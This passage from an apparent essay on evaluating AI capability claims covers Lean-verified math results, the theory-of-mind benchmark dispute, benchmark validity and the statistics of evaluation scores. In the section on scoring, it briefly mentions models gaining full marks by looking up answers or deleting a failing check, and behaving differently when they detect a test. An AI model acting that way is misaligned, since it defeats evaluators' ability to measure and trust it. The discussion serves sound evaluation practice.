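Counting failed attempts also raises the estimate of computing used per result. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average excludes the attempts that produced no result, which were the majority. If those attempts took as much computing as the successful ones, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours for each problem it solved or advanced.

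OpenAI had been less forthcoming in August, when it announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took this to be the cost of each result. He pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems. That would be a success rate of 2%, and if each failure also cost $2,000, OpenAI would have spent about $100,000 per solution. The rumor may be wrong, and the ten proofs can't be used to check it.

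Even when the number of problems tried is known, a success rate describes only those problems and the procedure used. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The later problems may have been much harder, so the fall to 9% doesn't mean that the company's models got worse. The most celebrated October result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing. The 9% is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do with more computing time.

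TechSpot argues in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that the release was a broader test than OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, on which the company had spent millions of dollars. But outsiders could not use the model. They can check the 372 results themselves but have to trust OpenAI about the 4,000 attempts.

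### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its remaining zeros are complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. They used four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen the criteria to suit this proof.

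The formal statement was older still. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal 16 months earlier. In ordinary notation, where ζ is the zeta function, it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

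The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined. A number theorist can compare this line with a textbook in a minute, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's files prove it.

The statements of other theorems are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement in Lean depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

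Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof and got the same file. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an assumption.

Lean could still contain a bug that lets it accept a false proof, and Buzzard mentions that it has had one. The communities therefore ran the proof through several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Older versions of two checkers did not support a feature the proof used, so they could not process it. Sutherland recorded this as "declined" and explained that it was not a rejection. A newer version of one of the two accepted the proof.

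Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work. The fastest checker took less than four minutes on Sutherland's machine, though it needed about 50 gigabytes of memory.

All this settles whether the theorem is true, but almost nothing about who found the proof. The certification credits Alpöge and does not mention Claude, and it would be just as valid if a person had written every line. No one could have, since at 100 lines a day it would take more than 450 years, but the length doesn't show where the ideas came from. The ideas in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, came from people, though the proof runs to 13 million lines.

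Readers have to rely on other records to judge Claude's share of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This first-hand testimony supports the claim that a mathematician and Claude found the proof together, but not that Claude would have found it alone. To judge that, outsiders would need the prompts and drafts, or another run without Alpöge's guidance.

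A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was almost certainly a new result, because mathematicians had looked for one for 167 years. It is harder to judge how much of the argument is new. Two days after the release, nobody had yet understood the proof, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but it cannot compare the ideas with earlier work.

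In August, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a lesser result about the zeta function. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied how that result related to earlier research. Separately, Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version.

The November proof showed that Claude could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its failure in August did not mean that it couldn't.

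### What a checked result can replace

A single checked result can show that a language model is able to do something, without a systematic test. Running Claude on a thousand more problems would not make the Riemann proof more correct, or make it more certain that AI can contribute to a major theorem. The claim still has to state the conditions, such as a mathematician's guidance, and someone has to keep a record that the system produced the result under those conditions.

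A single result, however famous, cannot show how often a model succeeds. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis and failed on 3,999 other problems would have a success rate of 0.025%. Even hundreds of checked results give only the number of successes, and a rate also requires the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's early research results as "an existence proof" and presents Epoch's fixed list of open problems as a way to answer some of the remaining questions.

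A company can also let others check how many problems its model attempted, by publishing the list of problems before the model starts and then reporting the result for each. Outside mathematicians can also set the problems, as they did in First Proof, a trial that used unpublished research questions.

### Checking outputs in other fields

People can often check computer programs too, by running them. *RealWorld* is a standard practice project for web developers, with official tests for anyone's version of the site. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) presents a version that passed those tests, which shows that the site can be built in Lean. Asked whether it was ready for real use, the author answered "somewhat". A program can pass every test and still have a security hole, so people need to know exactly what the computer checked, as they do with a Lean proof.

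Unlike a result that readers can check for themselves, a diagnosis such as "this is Lyme disease" contains nothing that lets them verify it. A laboratory test may confirm it later, but a model can guess a common illness correctly, and a patient may recover whatever the doctor does. To judge a user's story about a model that identified a rare disease, readers need to know what the user told the model, how many other diseases it suggested and how many similar cases it got wrong.

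Advice is even harder to check, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Someone who takes a model's advice to change jobs and is happy a year later might have been just as happy in their old job. To find out whether such advice helps, researchers have to compare many people who received it with similar people who did not.

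## What a benchmark must control

To find out whether a model can diagnose illnesses or work out what people are thinking, researchers have to give it many tasks and score its answers. Such a test is easy to build for eight-digit multiplication, because a computer can generate as many random problems as needed and everyone agrees on what multiplication is. Most other abilities are harder to define, sample and score, and a mistake at any of these steps can produce a precise-looking number that is a poor measure of the ability.

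Many of these mistakes came up in a 2023 dispute over whether language models had developed theory of mind. The models are now obsolete, but the main study gives scores from before and after its author corrected the test, so readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

### The theory-of-mind dispute

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one classic type, a container's label doesn't match its contents, and the child has to predict what a newcomer will think is inside. In another, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look for it.

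Michal Kosinski of Stanford's business school gave several models 40 tasks of these two types. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), he reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, which he compared with children aged three and a half, and the second solved 70%, which he compared with children aged six. The newest version, GPT-3.5, solved 90%.

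Marcus and Davis wrote their BLOG@CACM warning against famous puzzles in reply to Kosinski's study. More than 11,000 scientific articles cited the two papers that introduced the study's tasks, and at least seven Wikipedia articles discussed them. Kosinski's research assistant had written new stories for the study, so GPT-3.5 was unlikely to have memorized their wording, but it could easily have learned the pattern.

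Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, looked for signs of this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) by altering two of the stories in eight ways. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label. Ullman then made the bag transparent, wrote that Sam couldn't read, had a trusted friend tell her what was inside, or had Sam fill the bag and write the label herself. In all four versions GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate, with probabilities from 87% to 98%. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark later moves it to a box. When asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

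Kosinski later rewrote his tasks in response to reviewers and added true-belief controls. These are nearly identical stories in which the character has no reason to be wrong, for example because Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label. A model that simply assumes the character is mistaken will pass the false-belief story and fail the controls. The results are in Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*:

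| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Rewritten tasks with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | – | 75% |

Ullman's suspicion about GPT-3.5 was largely right, since the model lost most of its score on a better test. GPT-4 kept most of its score, which is much harder to explain by a habit of assuming that characters are wrong.

### Defining the ability and choosing the tasks

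Kosinski's first title referred to theory of mind, but his tasks tested the understanding of false beliefs in very short stories. Marcus and Davis complain that researchers often confuse an ability with one test of it, and that false beliefs are only a small part of what people understand about each other. A score on these tasks may be accurate and still have low construct validity as a measure of theory of mind.

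The first step is to define the ability being tested, including what the definition leaves out. Without this, nobody can say which tasks belong in the benchmark or which failures count against a model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, suggests that when people disagree about a term, a benchmark's makers can at least specify what does not count. For instance, they can specify that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning.

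A definition also helps separate the ability being tested from other skills the task requires. Kosinski argued that GPT-3.5 might have failed the transparent-bag story because it didn't understand transparency. He compared the model to underprivileged children who got an intelligence test question wrong because they had never heard of a regatta. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the extra skill on its own. If a model can't say what is visible through clear plastic, its answer about Sam's beliefs is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

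The next step is to choose tasks that represent the whole ability. Many benchmark makers use whatever questions are easy to get, which is called convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A better method is to list the kinds of task that the ability covers and draw questions at random from each. For beliefs, the list might include those that characters form from what they see, what others tell them and what they work out for themselves, with some true and some false. A small benchmark built this way can be more informative than a large convenience sample, and it costs less to run.

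Ullman also argues that averages can mislead. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Reporting a success rate of over 99% for multiplication would be misleading, because the machine has probably memorized a table of small products. This is a good argument when the failures follow a pattern. A single mistake on a large product would be much weaker evidence, since a model that can multiply also makes occasional mistakes. A tester would need to try more three-digit products to tell whether the model can multiply.

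### Keeping familiar questions out

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, gives an example of how much contamination may raise a score. The science benchmark SciEval includes both fixed public questions and newly generated ones. GPT-4 got 65% of the fixed physics questions right but only 26% of the generated ones. Part of that gap could be because the generated questions were harder. Testers can rule this out by checking that people find both sets equally difficult.

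Benchmark makers can keep questions private, generate new ones, or search common training data for the benchmark's source material. They can also add a canary string to their files, a unique piece of text that makes the benchmark easy to recognize in a training set. None of these methods is a complete solution. A canary string works only if developers look for it, and outsiders have to trust the owner of a private test about the quality of its questions.

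New wording doesn't remove a familiar pattern either, as Kosinski's stories showed. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark can become less informative even when developers act in good faith. Developers keep the training methods that raise the score, so over time their methods become suited to that test.

### Fixing the configuration and checking the scorer

Ullman's paper accidentally shows that a small change in configuration can alter a result. He first reported that GPT-3.5 had failed two questions about the transparent bag, one about what Sam believed was inside and one about which food she was delighted to find. Later he noticed that his prompt had a double space before "Sam finds the bag". With a single space, GPT-3.5 still got the first question wrong but got the second right, with a 58% probability for "popcorn". If he had not published the prompt and corrected the mistake,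 readers would have attributed the second wrong answer to a failure of reasoning rather than to an extra space.

Testers need to tune prompts and settings on different questions from the ones they use for the reported score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls neglecting this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, without looking at the final questions beforehand. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that would leave only 100 to 150 for the reported score. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and very large benchmarks can use a smaller share for tuning.

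Results also depend on which company runs the model. Two providers can offer nominally the same model with different limits on the length of text it can read, or in a compressed form that performs worse. The network advises evaluators to try a few questions before a full test and investigate if the results are far from the developer's published scores.

The simplest scoring rule counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly. This rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it can mark reasonable answers as wrong. Kosinski's program checked the first word of each answer, and he then read the irregular ones himself. He accepted "colorful, vibrant leaflets" where the expected answer was "leaflets". But "valuable evidence" counted as wrong in a detective story whose expected answers were "bullets" and "pills", though he admits that such answers were not clearly mistaken.

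Researchers often use another language model to judge longer answers. Fodor cites a study in which a system that gave the same output to every instruction fooled judges such as GPT-4 about 80% of the time. Current judges are presumably harder to fool, but it is still worth following the network's recommendation to have people mark a representative sample and compare their marks with the judge's.

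How a tester combines marks can change the result as much as the marks themselves. To get credit for one of Kosinski's revised tasks, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly. If a model answers each prompt correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass only about 44% of the tasks (0.95¹⁶). Some of GPT-3.5's fall from 60% to 20% may therefore have come from having to answer more prompts correctly, even if the controls were no harder than the original stories.

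A model can also get full marks without doing the task, for example by finding the answers online or deleting a check that its code fails. Average scores don't reveal this, so someone has to read some of the transcripts. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, sometimes without mentioning the test.

### Comparing models with people

Readers often need a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks, to tell whether a benchmark score is high or low. That baseline depends on which people are tested. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Fodor reports that experts in the relevant subject got 65% right, while other people got 34% with unrestricted use of the internet. Guessing would give 25%. A model that scored 50% would do better than the non-experts but worse than the experts.

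Giving people and models the same conditions can still favor one side. In RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine learning assignments, both could submit trial solutions and see their scores. Fodor points out that people with eight hours could make little use of this feedback, whereas models could quickly try many slight variations and keep the best. That speed helps if a company wants good scores on such assignments, but it is less relevant to whether models understand the problems as well as researchers do.

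The claim that GPT-4 performs like a six-year-old rests on a loose comparison. GPT-4 scored 75% on Kosinski's test, but the children hadn't answered the same questions. Kosinski took their average scores from an analysis of 178 earlier studies. He also notes that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* has a much better baseline, the results of 1,907 people on the same tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to recognize a faux pas, which is a tactless remark by someone who doesn't realize it is tactless. LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, beat people only at recognizing faux pas.

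Both faux pas results looked odd beside the human baseline, and it took altered questions to explain them. These showed that LLaMA2's success was illusory, possibly because the models tended to answer that speakers were ignorant whatever the story said. The GPT models could make the right inference, but their answers were too cautious to commit to it.

### What altered questions can show

If a model passes a task but fails a version that people find equally easy, it probably didn't solve the original the way people do. It is harder to tell which ability the model lacks. When Ullman put the cat on top of the basket instead of inside it, GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would look where he had left the cat, although it had been moved onto the box, where he could see it. Ullman acknowledges that this could be a failure of theory of mind, of understanding the scene, or of understanding words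 such as "on" and "in".

A handful of altered questions also can't establish how often a model fails. Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of 40 tasks and written eight variations, and Ullman writes that he did not describe every case he tried. The objection is correct, but the original claim still doesn't hold, because a few clear failures were enough to show that GPT-3.5's ability wasn't robust. Kosinski's own controls then measured how often it failed.

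Models have since become much better at handling alterations of this kind. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on Ullman's, in case newer models had trained on the originals. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude. On five of the seven kinds of alteration they report, Claude scored 100% with its reasoning switched on and 70% with it switched off.

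Nearly every model failed the other two kinds. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. All the models predicted that he would look on the chest, and they got no marks because he would see the flower in plain view on the suitcase. In the other, both containers are transparent, and only GPT-5 got even partial credit.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room, but the wording may be a simpler explanation. Ullman's version of the first story included the sentence "John looks around the room", and the new version has no equivalent. A reader could reasonably think that Adu still believes the flower is on the chest as he walks in. The models also did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, so their errors can't come from a general inability to handle transparency. De Haan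 and colleagues did not give the stories to people. If many people also answered "the chest", the questions would be at fault.

Researchers can still make models fail if they search for hard cases. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, cite a 2025 study that used stories selected to make models fail. GPT-4o got 9% of them right and an open Llama model got none right. Such stories reveal weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how well the models do on ordinary stories. Sahin and colleagues also note that adults sometimes fail altered items.

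*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that simple changes to the tests can still worsen their performance. This is a fair summary of the position in late 2026. The classic tasks no longer separate good models from better ones. A benchmark must test both people and the newest models to show whether the models fail any altered tasks that people reliably pass.

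### Methods from the study of babies and animals

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study infants and animals. These psychologists can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, and have learned to distrust impressive behavior. Mitchell made the case in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and summarized it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

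She advises starting with skepticism about one's own first impression. Clever Hans, a German horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and a board of investigators declared his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading people's expressions, which the board could not have discovered by collecting more right answers under the original conditions.

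Mitchell's other main example is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill. A second puppet pushed the climber up and a third pushed it down, and nearly all the babies later reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only in the helpful scenes. When they moved the bounce to the unhelpful scenes, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first group replied with new experiments in 2015. In 2024, a repeat of the original study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

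Mitchell considers such exchanges essential to science but finds them rare in AI research. In their letter about Kosinski's study, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) likewise ask for more of the controls that animal researchers use to rule out explanations such as learned associations.

Mitchell also wants researchers to find out how a model gets its answers. She and her colleagues gave three models and a group of people a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC, and asked for the rule behind each solution. When they solved a puzzle, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In some of the other cases, a model had found a pattern in the numbers the researchers used to represent colors, a pattern people could not see in the colored grid. Judging the models by accuracy alone would have overestimated their grasp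 of the concepts.

A benchmark can also underestimate what a model can do. When the same models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but couldn't apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. Psychologists call this a gap between competence and performance. Researchers can detect it with an error analysis, in which they sort the wrong answers by cause.

Sahin and colleagues looked directly for the mechanism behind false-belief answers. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, and studied its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. They recorded one head's output while the model read a story, substituted it while the model read a slightly different story, and measured how much the answer shifted. One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched the facts, and a later group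 retrieved the answer.

The first group did much the same job when the outdated information was in a photograph or in a computer program's copy of a list. Signals taken from the photograph stories also changed the model's answers about beliefs. So the model seems to pass false-belief tests by using a general method for noticing outdated information. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has machinery specific to beliefs, but a correct answer about where John will look is not evidence that it does.

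### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how often benchmark makers take such precautions, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not present a suitable benchmark, leaving 522, and human reviewers chose the final 445. The 29 reviewers, all experts in the field, answered questions about each paper's definition, tasks, scoring and claims.

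They ended with eight recommendations, which appear here with the most relevant findings:

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | 78.2% of benchmarks gave a definition |
| Measure that ability and nothing else | 21.1% required answers in a set format, which can itself be hard for models |
| Choose representative tasks | 17.1% used any random sampling |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took questions from existing benchmarks |
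| Prepare for contamination | – |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test |
| Analyze the errors | – |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% offered evidence for it |

Reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% compared models with people. The paper is inconsistent about how many benchmarks used convenience sampling. It reports that 12.3% relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" in part, but later treats 27.0% as the total.

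These percentages are approximate. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might have reached noticeably different figures. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything published after 2024. Even so, 16.0% is so low that no plausible amount of disagreement among reviewers would change the conclusion that statistical practice in these papers is poor.

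Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They praise its clear description, its freshly written questions and its repeated runs. They would have added private questions, an error analysis and a built-in calculator, so that slips in arithmetic did not count as failures of reasoning. Models also scored significantly lower on a new set of similar problems, which suggests contamination. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that people should be more careful about treating its results as evidence of general logical reasoning.

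### Official guidance

NIST published AI 800-2, its draft voluntary guidelines for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, in January 2026. The three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every purpose. The document that the International Network issued in July 2026 still links to the initial draft, so NIST had probably not released a final version by then.

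The network wrote its document for outside evaluators, who mostly use benchmarks that other people have built. Some of its instructions on defining an ability match Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. The document also takes three principles from NIST's draft: tests should allow fair comparisons between models, resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and control costs.

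These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt simplifies comparison, but the prompt may suit one model and not another. The network says the scoring should always be the same, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators should also keep full logs, report uncertainty and record every setting they tried, including the ones they abandoned.

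The network does not cover how to build a benchmark or interpret its results. This is a large gap, because an evaluator could follow every instruction on logs and settings and still make an unsupported claim that a model has theory of mind.

### Do benchmarks mislead about general ability?

Fodor argues that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to models' general abilities. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Companies compete for the top score, so they choose designs, training data and settings that raise their scores without necessarily improving other abilities to match. One study he describes found that training models on some benchmarks doubled their scores on those benchmarks and lowered their scores on others.

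Fodor's deeper objection is that a task that requires understanding from a person may not require it from a machine. Chess programs defeated world champions without becoming good at anything else. Experts' lead over other people was wider on GPQA's harder questions, but language models did about as well on those as on the easier ones. What is difficult apparently differs between models and people, so a human exam can't be assumed to measure the same thing in both. He also reports interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about models. Most doubted that the scores were relevant to real work.

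Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test may give inaccurate scores and still rank models correctly. Kosinski's corrections to his tasks cut the score of GPT-3's second version from 70% to 5%, GPT-3.5's from 90% to 20% and GPT-4's from 95% to 75%, but the models' order stayed the same.

Results in mathematics support this reply. In early 2025 Fodor doubted that high scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and difficult problems, would require real mathematical competence, since the problems have numerical answers and nobody grades the reasoning. Models have since proved theorems that had been open for decades, and computers have checked many of the proofs, so the rising mathematics scores were not merely the result of guessing.

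Still, the ranking of models is reliable only if the test's flaws affect them all about equally. A model trained on the test questions could rank above a better one. The size of the gap between models is even less reliable. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by five percentage points on Kosinski's original tasks, but by 55 once the controls were added. A buyer who saw only the first result might reasonably have kept the older model.

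## How many trials a claim needs

A benchmark score is an estimate. If a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, it scores 80%, but 500 other questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The likely size of that difference determines which claims the score can support.

### The margin around a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the rate it estimates. For a success rate p on n independent questions, it is

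√(p(1 − p)/n)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. It is largest when a model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. Testers therefore usually give a 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of one point would take about 6,150. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error in brackets under every score, along with the number of questions.

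The formula is unreliable for small tests. For a model that gets 19 of 20 questions right, it gives an interval from 85% to an impossible 105%. For a model that gets all 20 right, it gives a margin of zero, as if 20 questions had proved the model perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula on simulated test results, where the true rate was known. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either a Bayesian method or Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula, which gives 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. Small tests are common because hard questions take a lot of work to write. Some categories of FrontierMath have fewer than three problems.

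By the usual 95% standard, 20 successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, because a model that fails 14% of the time has a 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, here 15%. It takes about 300 successes without a failure to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

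The same arithmetic applies to claims of inability. Twenty failures without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 78% on the same 500 questions. If the two scores came from separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. The interval for the two-point gap would run from about −3 to +7, so the second model might well be better.

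This calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. In a paired comparison, the tester compares the models question by question. Say they got the same result on 450 questions, and of the other 50 the first model won 30 and lost 20. The standard error of the gap is now

√((0.10 − 0.02²)/500)

where 0.10 is the share of questions on which the models differed and 0.02 is the gap. That comes to 1.4 points, and the interval shrinks to between −0.8 and +4.8. Questions that both models find easy or both find hard no longer add noise. But the interval still includes zero, and two equally good models would split 50 disagreements at least this unevenly about 20% of the time.

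With the same pattern of wins and losses, it would take about 960 questions for the interval just to exclude zero. Even that is too few for planning a test. If the true gap is two points, about half of all tests will show a smaller one, so a test with 960 questions would miss the difference about half the time. By Miller's formula, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 1,950 questions:

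(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.02²)/0.02²

Without pairing, the figure would be about 6,500.

These two models, which differ on 50 of 500 questions, are also easier to compare than most. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually about as large as that of a single model's score. Two models that score around 80% would therefore typically differ on about 80 of 500 questions, and detecting a two-point gap between them would take about 3,100 questions.

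### Where the variation comes from

The standard error of a score reflects random variation in which questions the tester chose and in how the model happened to answer them.

Bjarnason and colleagues' results for coding agents show how large each part can be. One agent averaged 34.4% on 500 repair tasks. A single run has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the agent's scores over ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Variances, the squares of these figures, add up, so about half the variance came from rerunning the agent and half from the choice of tasks. More runs would reduce only the variance from rerunning, so even after thousands of runs, the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind would be uncertain by about three points either way.

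Small differences early in a run can change the result. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of a model at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

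Across all the agents and settings that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran an agent once before a change and once after it could see a three-point improvement when nothing had improved. The team calculates that detecting a true two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These run counts account only for variation between runs, so they are enough to determine which version is better on those 500 tasks, but not on similar tasks.

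Large gaps can remain clear even when scores vary a lot. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, the same agent came first in all three rounds, with scores of 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%.

Testers can reduce the variation between answers by asking each question several times and averaging. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always does. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Averaging works especially well with pairing. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two models must reach about 11 points to be significant without either method. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging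 lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because it can change what the test measures. For example, if a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to certainty across a set of true-or-false questions, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one half, and scores 75%. That higher score doesn't measure how well the model does at its normal setting.

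#### Related questions

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, one such test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When Miller allowed for these clusters in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test the correction raised the standard error by just 10%, so testers have to calculate it each time. Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3 had the same problem on a smaller scale, since many of them shared a prompt.

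#### Prompt wording

A tester who puts 10,000 questions into one template gets a precise score for that template. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the right answers, by adding typos or spaces or by rewording them. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. For some models, up to half the variation in whether answers were right came from the alterations. That share is an upper limit because each version ran only once, so it includes ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have been less affected by the alterations at its usual settings.

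The choice of an AI judge has a similar effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that intervals that don't account for the choice of judge and its instructions become less trustworthy as data grows. More data narrows the interval around a figure that one judge has skewed. Testers can deal with both problems by spreading the questions over several wordings and judges, and including the differences between them in the margin of error.

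### Best of several tries, and every try

An average can also hide how a model succeeds. Model A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest. Model B has a 50% chance on every task, every time:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
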